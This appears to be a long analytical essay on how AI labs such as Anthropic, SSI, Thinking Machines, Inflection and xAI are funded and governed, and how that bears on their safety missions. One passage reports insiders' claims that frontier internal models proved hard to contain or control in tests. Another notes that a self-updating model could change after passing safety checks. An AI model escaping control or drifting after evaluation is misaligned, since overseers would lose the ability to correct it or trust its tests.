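Anthropic has put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund. At the offer price, the shares were worth about $70 billion, more than almost any charitable foundation has. The fund can't vote its shares, so it has no influence over Anthropic. By contrast, OpenAI's foundation owned about 22% of OpenAI after the March 2026 funding round and appoints the company's directors.

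Each founder has also pledged to give away 80% of their stock. According to Lichtenberg, each owns about 240 million Class A shares. At $83 a share:

- Each founder's stake was worth 240 million × $83, or about $19.9 billion.
- The pledge covers about $15.9 billion of that and leaves about $4 billion.
- For all seven founders, the pledges come to about $112 billion.

A founder who honors the pledge keeps only a fifth of any gain in the value of their shares, so greed should be a weaker reason to take risks with a dangerous model. But a founder may still want the share price to rise in order to give away $30 billion instead of $16 billion. Founders can also rush a release because they want to beat a competitor or believe the model will do good, and the pledge doesn't reduce either motive.

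The founders would keep control of Anthropic after giving the shares away. They own about 9% of the company now and would own less than 2% after the gifts, but their Class F share would still carry 50.1% of the vote. Lichtenberg notes that they could give away 98% of their stock and still have control.

In most companies, a controlling owner who makes bad decisions loses a lot of money. Anthropic's founders would bear less than 2% of the losses directly. That could help the mission, because they would lose little money by turning down a profitable release, but they would also lose little by misjudging which releases are dangerous.

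### Coxon's warning and the lawsuit over a slowdown

Jacob Coxon resigned in September with a public warning about the industry's speed, but Anthropic still went ahead with its listing. This showed how hard it would be for the company to slow down.

Amodei proposed that the leading labs respond to the danger by slowing down together. He asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that they could discuss safety. Altman said safety work didn't need to wait for a waiver.

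On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division. According to the Associated Press, they claim that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower development. If those public statements are their only evidence, the case looks weak, because executives can favor a slowdown without agreeing to carry one out. But even a weak suit gives company lawyers a reason to keep their executives out of the talks Amodei wanted. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the issue. Most respondents opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

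American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell. A lab can legally withhold a model on its own, but it may then lose customers to labs that keep releasing theirs. If all the labs agreed to hold back, each would lose less business, but a court might find the agreement illegal.

Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will not carry out what it calls "Pacing the Frontier" by itself. It is willing to have evaluators embedded in the company, but it thinks the rest works only if the whole industry takes part. Anthropic has told investors that it is unlikely to slow down alone. Slowing down together with other companies is legally risky, so probably nobody will slow down unless the government steps in.

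### Whether Anthropic could hold back a model

On November 24, five days after the listing, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. These models were far more powerful than the public ones, and both companies had found them hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. The report relied on insiders and didn't count how many employees held each view, but it described a choice Anthropic may face.

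In one respect, the listing made it easier for Anthropic to hold a model back, because it gave the company more cash to get through a delay. Anthropic had about $131 billion before the listing, by Mowshowitz's estimate, and the sale added about $117 billion. The total of $248 billion is three and a half times the $70.7 billion it owes in the year from September 30. Anthropic would also keep earning money from its existing models, so it could survive a delay of a year.

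Shareholders could do little to prevent a delay. They cannot outvote the founders, and directors who weigh the mission against profit have a strong legal defense in court. Shareholders could sell their shares, which would lower the price without taking any money from Anthropic.

Employees would lose money in that fall, because much of their wealth is in Anthropic's stock. Before the listing they learned its value every few months, from a funding round or a tender offer, but now they can check it every minute and compare it with what a competitor offers. The *Harvard Law Review*'s article on OpenAI argued that employees and suppliers with large stakes can push a lab toward profit more effectively than ordinary shareholders can. Anthropic has given both groups more stock that they can sell now or will be able to sell later.

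In a longer delay, Anthropic would also have to meet the rest of the $900 billion of commitments. It ordered that computing capacity assuming its revenue would keep growing quickly. If customers left for a competitor with a stronger model, even $248 billion would not last. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that investors should test whether the authority to pause a release would remain after a missed revenue target.

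It is also unclear who would make the decision. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen any explicit requirement in the prospectus for the board to make such decisions. At OpenAI, the chief executive normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release, but a committee of the nonprofit has a written right to halt the release. If Anthropic has no similar rule, its directors would have to find out about a dangerous release in time and then overrule the chief executive, who is also a director.

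Anthropic has some record of holding back releases. It restricted Claude Mythos in April 2026, which evidently did the company little harm, since investors valued it at $965 billion a month later. But its revenue was growing very fast at the time, and it has not yet had to refuse a release while its sales were falling.

Keeping a model from customers is also different from slowing down, because a lab could still use the model to design its successor. Mowshowitz describes using models this way as the core of Anthropic's business plan. Staff at both companies have been debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic told Axios that this would not make a model safe, and it also said that it may slow down or hold back. Investors might not object much to internal-only use, because the model would still help the company compete. The public would then live with the risk of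 a powerful system that very few outsiders could examine.

### The case for and against insulation

The founders' control makes sense if the main danger is impatient shareholders. A fund manager who reports returns every quarter has good reason to want a profitable model released, while the harm from a catastrophe would be spread across everyone. If an ordinary board refused to release the model, shareholders could vote the directors out at the next annual meeting. Anthropic's board can refuse without that fear, as long as the founders and the trust agree with it.

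But insulating founders from shareholders protects whatever the founders decide, including a decision to go faster. Tallarita and his Harvard colleague Lucian Bebchuk have argued that freeing executives from shareholders for the sake of other groups tends to make executives less accountable without making them serve those groups any better. In *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (Frazier, 2026), Tallarita and Frazier discuss what would make a safety commitment last when it clearly conflicts with profit. Unequal voting rights alone cannot do this, because they put someone in charge without requiring that person to keep the commitment.

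The trust is supposed to provide the missing accountability. Frazier called the choice of five people to oversee such decisions "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He also said that the founders' role in selecting the first trustees could either help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. Mowshowitz made the more practical objection that if the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, it can restrain them only as long as one of the two groups accepts the restraint.

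Outsiders would also find it hard to tell whether the arrangement was working. Sarah Kreps of Cornell told Ortutay that people in Silicon Valley live in "echo chambers" and sincerely believe that what they do is good for humanity. A company's public benefit is much harder to measure than its profit, and Anthropic has wide freedom to choose the measure. It will be able to report how many billions its fund and founders have given away, but not how many disasters it has prevented. People may judge the mission by the donations because they are easy to count, even though Anthropic's charter is about how it develops AI.

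Gadinis (2026), a Berkeley Law professor, argues that Anthropic's mission "needs machinery". The embedded evaluators that Anthropic is willing to accept are a start, because outsiders with access to its strongest models could judge some of the dangers. They would be far more useful if Anthropic let them publish their findings and committed in advance to delaying a release when they reported a serious danger. The founders have enough votes to pass such a rule in a stockholder vote, so they could not blame the stock market if Anthropic failed to adopt one.

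## Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines: raising billions before a product

Two people at the center of OpenAI's crisis in November 2023 later left to start their own labs. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024. Mira Murati, whom the board had made interim chief executive, launched Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. Investors gave SSI about $3 billion and Thinking Machines $2 billion before either had a product. Neither lab is known to have anything like Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's foundation, so their missions depend mostly on the founders.

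### One goal and one product

Sutskever's co-founders were Daniel Gross, who had led AI projects at Apple, and Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI. In its founding statement, Safe Superintelligence calls itself a "straight-shot" lab with "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", meaning an AI far more capable than people that does not endanger them. It promises to avoid distraction from "product cycles" and says its business model protects its work from "short-term commercial pressures". Sutskever told Bloomberg that the company would "not do anything else" until it had built a safe superintelligence, Global Village Space reports.

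DeepMind's founders had made a similar pitch in 2010, when few investors took it seriously. By 2024 investors had seen what ChatGPT could earn, and Sutskever had contributed to the research behind it.

The plan avoids a problem OpenAI had in 2022, when a revenue target set partly to satisfy Microsoft shaped what its staff worked on. A lab without customers doesn't have to rush a release, and it can use nearly all its computing for research. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever argued that SSI was therefore closer to its larger rivals in research budget than in total budget.

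But the statement commits SSI to very little that an outsider could check. SSI plans to make its AI more capable as quickly as it can while keeping safety ahead, but it has not explained how it would measure this or who would decide. Hetzner (2024) pointed out that the founders also had not said how investors would earn a return, or whether SSI would cap their profits as OpenAI then did. SSI relied on investors' money for its first two years, so it was free of commercial pressure only while that money lasted.

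### What the investors bought

| Date | Raised | Valuation | Investors included |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2024 | $1 billion | $5 billion | Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia, DST Global, SV Angel |
| April 2025 | $2 billion | $32 billion | Greenoaks, Alphabet, Nvidia |
| July 2026 | Reportedly $5 billion | Not disclosed | Nvidia |

*英伟达投资OpenAI联合创始人苏茨克维AI实验室SSI* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives the first two valuations and reports that SSI had only ten employees at the first round. Investors therefore valued SSI at $500 million per employee. Seven months later the valuation was more than six times as high, though SSI had published no research and sold nothing.

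SSI may have raised more than the table shows. Sutskever put the total at $3 billion in November 2025, but the data company PitchBook counted $7 billion before Nvidia's 2026 investment, according to 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026). Either SSI raised another $4 billion without announcing it, or PitchBook's figure is wrong.

The venture firms have said little in public about why they invested. Sequoia Capital's website describes SSI using the company's own slogan. Gross told Reuters in 2024 that SSI wanted backers who supported spending a couple of years on research before bringing a product to market, so the first investors knew they would have to wait.

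NVIDIA (2026) announced that it invested in SSI after "rare access" to its research, and that the two companies will work together on Nvidia's current and future computing systems. The word "rare" suggests that some earlier investors had seen much less. SSI had relied mainly on chips from Google, whose parent company is also an investor. It will now get ten times as much computing power, on Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems.

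Nvidia also gains a well-known customer. In *前OpenAI首席科学家获英伟达"重仓"，安全超级智能迎来算力飞跃*, 卜 sees Nvidia's investments in SSI and Thinking Machines as a way to tie famous founders to its chips. Globes, in *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), expects SSI to pay the money back by buying Nvidia's processors. If so, Nvidia could profit from the deal even if SSI never builds a superintelligence.

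### Pricing a company with no revenue

Investors usually value a company by estimating its future profits. With SSI they can only guess how likely it is to succeed and how much success would be worth. Suppose a fund buys shares at the $32 billion valuation, and that in seven years SSI is worth either $1 trillion or nothing:

- If SSI sells no more shares, success multiplies the fund's money by $1,000 billion ÷ $32 billion, or about 31. The fund breaks even if the chance of success is 32 ÷ 1,000 = 3.2%.
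- If later funding rounds halve the fund's stake, success multiplies its money by only about 15.6, so it needs a 6.4% chance.
- If the fund also wants to earn 20% a year, it needs an average of 1.2⁷ = 3.58 times its money. The chance then has to be 3.58 ÷ 15.6, or about 23%.

The same method gives these break-even chances:

| Return the fund wants | No dilution | Stake halved |
| --- | --- | --- |
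| None | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| 20% a year | 11% | 23% |
| 30% a year | 20% | 40% |

A fund that wants a normal venture return has to be far more confident of success than the 3.2% figure suggests. Its stake will also very likely be diluted, because a lab that increases its computing tenfold has to raise the money to pay for it.

The answer depends just as much on how much the company would be worth if it succeeded. If that were $5 trillion instead of $1 trillion, the 23% would fall to under 5%. In 2025 no AI lab was worth $1 trillion, but Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion when it went public in November 2026. An investor who expects superintelligence to be worth more than any existing company can justify almost any price this way, and nobody can yet show that the estimate is wrong.

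An investor can also make money before anyone knows whether the research works, as long as a later investor is more optimistic. By April 2025, the shares held by Safe Superintelligence's first-round investors were worth about six times what they had paid, after dilution.

### Meta's offer and the first model

Meta tried to buy SSI in 2025 and failed, according to i-SCOOP. Gross left at the end of June to join Meta's new superintelligence lab, and Sutskever became chief executive. In the interview with Patel, Sutskever said that he had turned Meta down while Gross, his co-founder, had in a sense said yes, and that nobody else from SSI had gone to Meta.

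Sutskever's refusal to sell is the best evidence that founder control can protect a mission. He gave up a large, certain payment, and SSI stayed independent. But Meta still hired one of the three founders without paying SSI's investors for the company, because employees can leave at any time.

SSI has been less firm about its promise to release nothing before superintelligence. Sutskever told Patel that the plan might change, partly because superintelligence could take longer than expected and partly because he saw value in the public experiencing powerful AI. In July 2026 SSI announced that its research was "worth scaling", though Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, reported that the company had no plans to sell anything soon. Within weeks Gavin Baker, whose firm Atreides has invested in SSI, said on a podcast that SSI planned to release its first model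 in August (机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026)). SSI does not appear to have released one by early December.

According to Globes, some of SSI's investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress toward a product. He had started to reconsider the straight-shot plan months before that report, so their pressure may not have been the cause. His argument for early release is also reasonable, since people can prepare better for a technology they have seen. But an outsider has no way to tell whether SSI would be releasing a model for the public's benefit or its investors', a doubt the straight-shot plan was supposed to prevent.

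The rumored model could also make safety harder to check. Globes reports speculation that it updates its own weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, as it reads new material. Current models keep the same weights after training, so testers examine the same system that customers later use. A model that kept learning might change after passing its tests. Earlier attempts failed because the models lost their safety restraints, and the experts Globes cites think SSI may have solved this problem, but the article says it is far from certain that SSI has built a safer AI.

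### Thinking Machines

Thinking Machines never promised to avoid products. Its mission is "to build AI that extends human will and judgment", and selling tools that people can adapt to their own purposes is part of that mission. Commercial success therefore conflicts with its mission less than with SSI's, but its mission also rules out very little.

Thinking Machines raised $2 billion in its first round, in July 2025. Andreessen Horowitz led the round, and Nvidia, AMD, ServiceNow and Cisco also invested, according to Parameter, which puts the valuation at $10 billion. Other reports put it at $12 billion, which includes the $2 billion raised.

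Murati kept an unusual amount of control. According to press reports from 2025, her vote on the board counts for one more than all the other directors' votes combined, so she can outvote them even if they all oppose her. Delaware law allows a company's charter to give one director extra votes. The founding team's shares reportedly carry 100 votes each, and the team agreed to let Murati cast them.

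Thinking Machines Lab began selling access to Tinker, a service for customizing AI models, in October 2025. In July 2026 it released Inkling, a model whose weights anyone can download. The company acknowledges in *Inkling* (2026) that the model is "not the strongest overall model available today". It released a second model, Inkling 2 Small, in November, according to DoNews' *Thinking Machines Lab以400亿美元估值融资50亿美元*.

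By then, many of the people investors had backed were gone. Co-founder Andrew Tulloch went to Meta in October 2025, and co-founders Barret Zoph and Luke Metz returned to OpenAI in January 2026. Стаценко reports in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* that a third of the team has left.

Investors still kept offering money. In March 2026 Nvidia made what Thinking Machines Lab (2026) called a "significant investment", alongside a plan to install at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's systems. Computing on that scale costs tens of billions of dollars. In September The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* reported that the company was discussing a valuation of at least $40 billion before the new money, and that the venture firm Accel was expected to lead. *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026) reported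 that the company hoped to raise $5 billion to $6 billion, about half of it from Nvidia. These details came from Andreessen Horowitz, which had been briefing its own investors and had an interest in a high price.

According to DoNews, the company was still seeking $5 billion at a $40 billion valuation in November, after talks at $50 billion had collapsed. If the new money is added to that valuation, the new investors would get about 11% of the company ($5 billion ÷ $45 billion).

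Thinking Machines' asking price had more than tripled since the first round, while a third of the staff had left. If investors had been paying only for the original team, the price should have fallen. They may also value the products, the access to Nvidia's chips and Murati. Nvidia's large share of the round also makes the price a less reliable guide to what investors think the company is worth, as suppliers' money did at OpenAI.

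### What protects the mission

SSI's founding statement mentions no trust, foundation or outside body with power over the company. SSI has not disclosed how its founders and investors divide the votes, so Sutskever's control is partly an assumption, though the fact that he turned down Meta suggests he has a great deal. Thinking Machines is reportedly a public benefit corporation, so its directors are allowed to favor the mission but don't have to.

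A founder with enough votes can refuse a buyer, dismiss hostile directors and ignore investors who want faster releases. But nobody can make the founder keep a promise, so Sutskever could reconsider SSI's central commitment without anyone's permission. He previously reversed his position on Altman's dismissal within days. A founder can also die or leave, and neither company has published a plan for who would then protect its mission.

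In June 2026, Murati argued that the AI industry has too few structural checks (Dina, 2026, *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product*). The known parts of her own company's structure protect her from investors but provide no check on her. She had watched OpenAI's board dismiss a chief executive and then collapse, so she had good reason to want a company where this could not happen. But the same structure also means that no board could remove her for neglecting the mission.

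Investors' patience protects a lab's mission only until the lab needs more money. If SSI had $3 billion and spent $500 million a year, it could go six years without raising more. If its computing and costs then rose tenfold, an extra $5 billion would last only one year. Nvidia's investment therefore helps SSI test its ideas, but SSI could also need to raise money again much sooner, and investors could then make new funding conditional on a product.

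The public probably can't enforce SSI's promises, because they are too vague for a court to apply easily and the people a safe superintelligence is supposed to benefit have no contract with the company. If SSI is an ordinary corporation, the law may also favor profit over the mission. A founder with a controlling stake could still refuse to sell it, since Delaware law doesn't normally force controlling stockholders to sell.

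### If the research fails

If a lab's plan fails, its investors may still recover money through a sale, because a team of leading researchers may be worth billions to a large company. Meta's interest in SSI showed that such buyers exist. If SSI's investors hold preferred stock, as venture investors usually do, even a disappointing sale might repay them in full.

This changes the earlier calculation. Suppose the fund still wants 20% a year and expects later rounds to halve its stake, but now gets its original money back if SSI fails:

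- Success returns 15.6 times its money, and failure returns 1 times.
- The break-even chance is (3.58 − 1) ÷ (15.6 − 1), or about 18%, down from 23%.

A fund that only wanted to avoid a loss could invest however small it thought the chance of success.

The argument against this is that struggling labs will tend to be sold. Once investors can recover their money by selling to Meta or Google, they have little reason to fund another uncertain year of research. The buyer would have made none of the lab's promises and could put the researchers to work on its own products.

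Investors may also overestimate how much of the researchers' value belongs to them. If SSI sold for $8 billion after raising $8 billion in preferred stock, the investors would take all the proceeds and the employees' ordinary shares would be worth nothing. The researchers would do better to accept jobs from the buyer directly, as Gross did. A buyer can also license the technology and hire the staff without buying the company, and then investors get only what the buyer agrees to pay them.

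If SSI's research succeeds, a sale is far from certain, because the company could raise more money privately or list its shares, as Anthropic did. If the research disappoints, a sale or a hiring deal seems the most likely outcome, and only the founders' refusal would prevent it. Sutskever turned Meta down when investors valued SSI at $32 billion and he still had money to spend. Refusing would be much harder if the money were running out and the same buyer had made offers to his researchers.

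## Inflection: when a larger company takes the staff and leaves the shares

In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost everyone at Inflection, a lab that had raised $1.5 billion to build a personal AI. It paid Inflection about $650 million, mostly to license its technology, but did not buy the company. Investors were promised a small profit. Inflection survived with new managers and a different business, while the staff who were supposed to carry out its mission went to work on Microsoft's products.

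### The pitch and the product

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started Inflection in March 2022 with the researcher Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman, who had also backed OpenAI. They set it up as a public benefit corporation (PBC) with the stated aim of "creating a personal AI for everyone".

Suleyman told the press that personal AI would be "the most transformational tool of our lifetimes" (OODA Loop). A month before the big funding round, Bill Gates, one of the investors, said that whoever won the market for personal agents would win "the big thing", because people would stop visiting search engines and Amazon (Fortune (2023)).

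In June 2023 Inflection AI (2023) announced that it had raised $1.3 billion from Microsoft, Nvidia, Gates, Hoffman and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The round valued the company at $4 billion. VentureBeat noted that Nvidia was the only new investor. Inflection was building a cluster of 22,000 Nvidia chips with the cloud company CoreWeave. At $30,000 each, the chips would cost $660 million, about half the round.

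Inflection released its free chatbot, Pi, in May 2023. It had trained Pi to be a sympathetic companion, and the underlying model scored close to the leading ones on standard tests, but few people used it. *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), a decision by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), ranks Pi tenth of 14 chatbots by British web visits in February 2024. Pi had less than 5% of the visits, while ChatGPT had 60 to 70%. Pi also wasn't growing as quickly as several of its competitors.

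Pi's main selling point, its emotional intelligence, was also hard to market because nobody had an objective way to measure it. Some competitors told the CMA that their chatbots had it too. Microsoft argued that subscriptions from so few users could never pay for training new models. Inflection had begun planning a service for businesses, but potential customers saw nothing in it that they could not get elsewhere. By early 2024, Inflection was reportedly trying to raise money again.

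### The deal step by step

Microsoft was already one of Inflection's investors and lenders. Four months earlier it had prepared to hire OpenAI's staff during the board crisis there. Its talks with Suleyman had apparently been under way for months when it announced the deal on March 19, and Nadella told Altman only the day before (Fortune (2024)). The deal had five parts:

- **Waiver.** Inflection and its equity holders gave up any claims against Microsoft over the hiring, for about $30 million. Microsoft's job offers depended on this agreement.
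- **License.** Microsoft paid $620 million for the right to use Inflection's technology and sell access to its models. The license was non-exclusive, so Inflection could sell the same rights to others.
- **Hiring.** Suleyman became chief executive of a new division, Microsoft AI, and Simonyan its chief scientist. Most of Inflection's 70 employees went with them.
- **Credit.** Microsoft enlarged an existing credit line to Inflection and loosened the limits on how Inflection could spend it.
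- **Support.** Some of the departed engineers helped Inflection's new staff for a transition period.

The CMA redacted the sums in its decision, so the figures come from a report by The Information, which Siegler quotes at length in *This is Expensive Coffee*. According to that report, Microsoft bought the license partly to protect itself from lawsuits by Inflection's investors if the staff it hired from Inflection did similar work at Microsoft.

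The same report says that investors in Inflection's first round, of $225 million, would get 1.5 times their money, and those in the $1.3 billion round 1.1 times. For two investors who had each put in $10 million:

- The early investor gets $10 million × 1.5 = $15 million. Over roughly two years, that is about 22% a year.
- The late investor gets $10 million × 1.1 = $11 million, a gain of 10% on money invested nine months before.

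The late investor might have earned much less than that annual rate. The Benton Institute's *FTC Opens Antitrust Probe of Microsoft AI Deal* reports that Inflection told investors it would repay them over time. If the $11 million arrived three years after the investment, the return would be about 3% a year.

Microsoft's $650 million fee could not have covered all these promises. Applied to all investors, the multiples come to $337.5 million for the first round and $1.43 billion for the second, or nearly $1.77 billion in total. The fee was about 37% of that. But Inflection probably had substantial unspent cash, and some of the original investment may have been computing credits that it did not need to repay in cash. Fast Company's *Microsoft's Inflection AI grab likely cost more than $1 billion* describes an internal document in which the expected cost of buying back equity was $380 million.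 That is close to the first round's share, so the early investors may have received cash while the later ones waited.

A source told Fast Company that the deal was probably worth more than $1 billion once pay was included. Suleyman's pay package took into account his stake in Inflection. A founder in this kind of deal can therefore recover some of the value of his shares through his new salary and stock, which outside investors cannot do.

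### No merger and no vote

Delaware law requires a company's stockholders to approve a merger or a sale of substantially all its assets. Inflection did neither, and it still owned its models, its brand and Pi. Its employees could resign without stockholders' approval. Venture investors often negotiate terms that treat an exclusive license of a company's main technology like a sale, but Inflection's license was not exclusive.

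The deal's structure also spared Inflection's board most of the questions that selling a PBC would have raised. In a sale, the directors would have had to weigh the price against the interests of Pi's users and the company's public benefit, and could have asked the buyer for commitments on both. Here they only had to approve a license and a release. They still had a duty to balance the same interests, but they had little bargaining power, because the staff could have left anyway and taken most of the company's value with them.

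Investors had some say, because Microsoft wanted the equity holders to sign the waiver. But they were only agreeing not to sue, in return for money. Nobody asked them to decide what should happen to the mission, and Pi's users had no say in the deal.

The waiver was probably worth more than its $30 million price. Hoffman sat on the boards of both Microsoft and Inflection, and was a partner at Greylock, one of the investors that received 1.5 times its money. Delaware law protects PBC directors who balance interests badly only if they have no conflict of interest. A stockholder who thought the price too low would have had an obvious basis for a challenge in Hoffman's other roles.

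Microsoft told the CMA that it already had its own chatbot, Copilot, and had no use for Pi, its users or its trademark. That is a plausible innocent explanation for the structure, since a company that wants only the team has little reason to buy the rest. The structure also leaves any benefit written into a lab's charter with the company the buyer doesn't want.

Inflection appointed Sean White as chief executive and turned to selling AI to businesses. It kept Pi running, but in August 2024 it announced a limit on free users' messages to save computing power, and let them export their data. The original aim arguably fared better at Microsoft, where the former team worked on Copilot for a much larger audience. But Microsoft is an ordinary corporation, and its directors have no duty to balance profit against Inflection's public benefit.

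### Britain calls it a merger

The CMA can review a deal when two "enterprises" cease to be distinct, and British law defines an enterprise as all or part of the activities of a business. Microsoft argued that it had acquired only "bare assets". It said that each employee had decided individually to resign and that no job offer depended on anyone else accepting.

The CMA disagreed in September 2024. It reasoned that the team brought shared know-how, established projects and ways of working, so Microsoft gained more than it could have by hiring the same number of people separately. The CMA added that acquiring the core team and its know-how would have been enough even without the license.

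A deal must also be large enough for the CMA to review. Inflection's British revenue was too small, so the CMA relied on a second test, which requires the combined businesses to supply at least 25% of some product. Copilot and Pi each had less than 5% of chatbot visits. The deal met this test only because the CMA counted ChatGPT as Microsoft's, reasoning that Microsoft could influence OpenAI's policy. A buyer without such a large market share might have escaped review.

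The CMA found that it could intervene, but it cleared the deal. Microsoft's internal documents rarely mentioned Inflection, competitors were not reacting to it, and others could copy its features. The CMA was investigating whether customers would lose a serious competitor, so Inflection's weakness counted in the deal's favor. Merger law of this kind can do little to protect a struggling lab's mission, because regulators can more easily approve the loss of a weaker lab.

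### Scrutiny in the United States

American companies must report acquisitions above a certain size and wait before completing them. The threshold was $119.5 million in 2024, far below what Microsoft paid. But WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026) explains that the reporting law covers purchases of assets, voting shares or controlling interests, so hiring people and taking a non-exclusive license may fall outside it. Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026), three senators who asked regulators to act, counter with a federal rule that requires officials to disregard any device used to avoid reporting and look at a deal's substance.

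The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began investigating the Inflection deal in 2024 and demanded documents going back two years, according to Redmond Channel Partner (2024). Microsoft said it was confident it had complied with the law. No case over the deal has become public.

Officials have since become more openly suspicious. In January 2026 FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said the agency would examine whether companies were using such deals to get around merger review. In March the agency's top antitrust official said the deals appeared designed solely to avoid reporting, according to Koenig's *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule* (2026). Yet Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026) describes the first half of the year as more permissive for technology mergers generally.

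The Justice Department is also investigating Nvidia's December 2025 deal with the chip startup Groq. The senators valued the deal at $20 billion, while Kitson (2026), in *US investigates Nvidia deal with Groq over possible antitrust violation*, valued it at $17 billion. The department could fine Nvidia but is not expected to reverse the deal, and it may find that Nvidia did nothing wrong (许, in *规避反垄断审查？*). Despite the inquiry, Nvidia was planning in August 2026 to pay $6 billion to license the models of another startup, Poolside, and to hire more than 100 of its staff.

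Regulators can still challenge a deal that the companies didn't report, but they lose something, mainly time. Once a team has spent a year at its new employer, a court can hardly order its members to return and rebuild the old company.

### Who gets the money

In an ordinary acquisition, a company's charter and share agreements largely determine who is paid. License-and-hire deals leave more to negotiation, and the results have varied. Amazon's deal with Adept and Google's with Character.AI followed Inflection's within five months. Google did another such deal in 2025 with Windsurf, a coding assistant company. The payouts below come from press reports at the time.

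| Lab and buyer | Who moved | Who was paid | Who was left out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adept, Amazon (June 2024) | Founders and about two-thirds of staff | Investors, who roughly recovered their money | Remaining staff, in a company without its founders |
| Character.AI, Google (August 2024) | Two co-founders and about a fifth of staff | Investors, at about 2.5 times the last valuation, and staff with vested shares | Staff whose shares had not vested |
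| Windsurf, Google (July 2025) | Chief executive, a co-founder and about 40 others | Investors and the people Google hired, about half each of $2.4 billion | Many of the other 200 or so employees, at first |

Another startup, Cognition, rescued Windsurf's remaining staff within days by buying the rest of the company and giving them a share of the proceeds, which they had no right to expect. The Character.AI deal was better for ordinary employees because the payment covered shares they already held. Most of Inflection's staff moved to Microsoft, so its later investors had more reason to be disappointed than its employees did.

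### The case that Microsoft rescued them

The deal's defenders can say that everyone with money or a job at stake did better than they had reason to expect. Inflection had an expensive cluster, a free product and very few users. If it had carried on, it might have spent the rest of its $1.5 billion and closed, leaving its investors with nothing. Instead, the investors were promised their money back with a little extra, and most employees got jobs at a company that could pay for the research they wanted to do. The remaining business got cash and a chance to find paying customers.

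The evidence about Pi supports much of this. But nobody argued to the CMA that Inflection would have failed without the deal, and the CMA assumed in its assessment that Inflection would have kept competing. The company had raised $1.3 billion only nine months before the deal. It could have cut its computing costs and tried the business market with its original team, or invited bids from other buyers. Those choices might have left investors worse off, and a founder who wanted to leave would have made them much harder.

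The rescue was also for investors and staff, a narrower group than the people a PBC claims to serve. Neither stockholders, a trust, nor a special class of shares could have forced Suleyman to stay. A lab could give its researchers reasons to stay, or require anyone who licenses its technology to accept its mission commitments. That requirement would have been awkward for Microsoft, which needed the license to protect itself from lawsuits, but it would probably also have lowered the price.

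## xAI: a benefit corporation absorbed by its founder's other companies

Elon Musk started xAI in Nevada in March 2023 as a benefit corporation that aimed to understand the universe. The company dropped that legal status in May 2024 without announcing it. It then bought Musk's social network, X, and took money from his carmaker, Tesla. In February 2026 it became part of his rocket company, SpaceX, which listed its shares that June and raised $75 billion. Musk was on both sides of every deal before the listing, and no outside body had the power to hold xAI to its mission.

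### Fourteen months as a benefit corporation

The Decoder reported that xAI, as a benefit corporation, had to have a "material positive impact" on society and the environment overall. This is standard wording for benefit corporations, so it did not commit xAI to anything specific about AI.

On paper, Nevada law requires more disclosure than Delaware law, which lets companies issue benefit reports every two years and keep them private. According to The Decoder, Nevada required xAI to get an outside assessment every year and to publish a report.

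Enforcement is weak in both states because it depends mainly on a company's own stockholders. Nevada also protects directors unusually well, since they rarely owe damages unless they committed fraud, intentional misconduct or a knowing violation of law. xAI never published a benefit report, according to an article on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, and no public penalty followed.

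State records show that xAI ended its benefit status on May 9, 2024, but the public learned of this only when CNBC reported it in 2025 (MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*). Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the group that found the filings, accused xAI of using the status for publicity. xAI did not answer questions about its reasons. It raised $6 billion later in May 2024, but there is no evidence that investors asked for the change.

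The change was awkward for Musk because he was accusing OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission at the time. A year later, in May 2025, his lawyer Marc Toberoff still described xAI in a court filing as "a public benefit corporation". This did little damage to his legal claim, which concerned gifts to a charity, since xAI had never been one. But it made it harder to believe that he was suing on principle rather than to slow down a competitor. The court dismissed his claims because he had sued too late, so it never had to weigh his motives.

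### What investors were offered

| Date | Raised | Valuation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2024 | $6 billion | $24 billion |
| December 2024 | $6 billion | Reportedly $45 billion to $50 billion |
| July 2025 | $5 billion of equity and $5 billion of debt | Not announced |
| January 2026 | $20 billion | $230 billion |

All but the last row come from press reports at the time.

Musk had already built Tesla and SpaceX, and xAI's main selling point was that it could build data centers faster than anyone else. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a late draft of its prospectus, xAI brought the first cluster of its Colossus data center online in 122 days. A new 100-megawatt site usually takes about two years. xAI saved some time by using an existing factory building.

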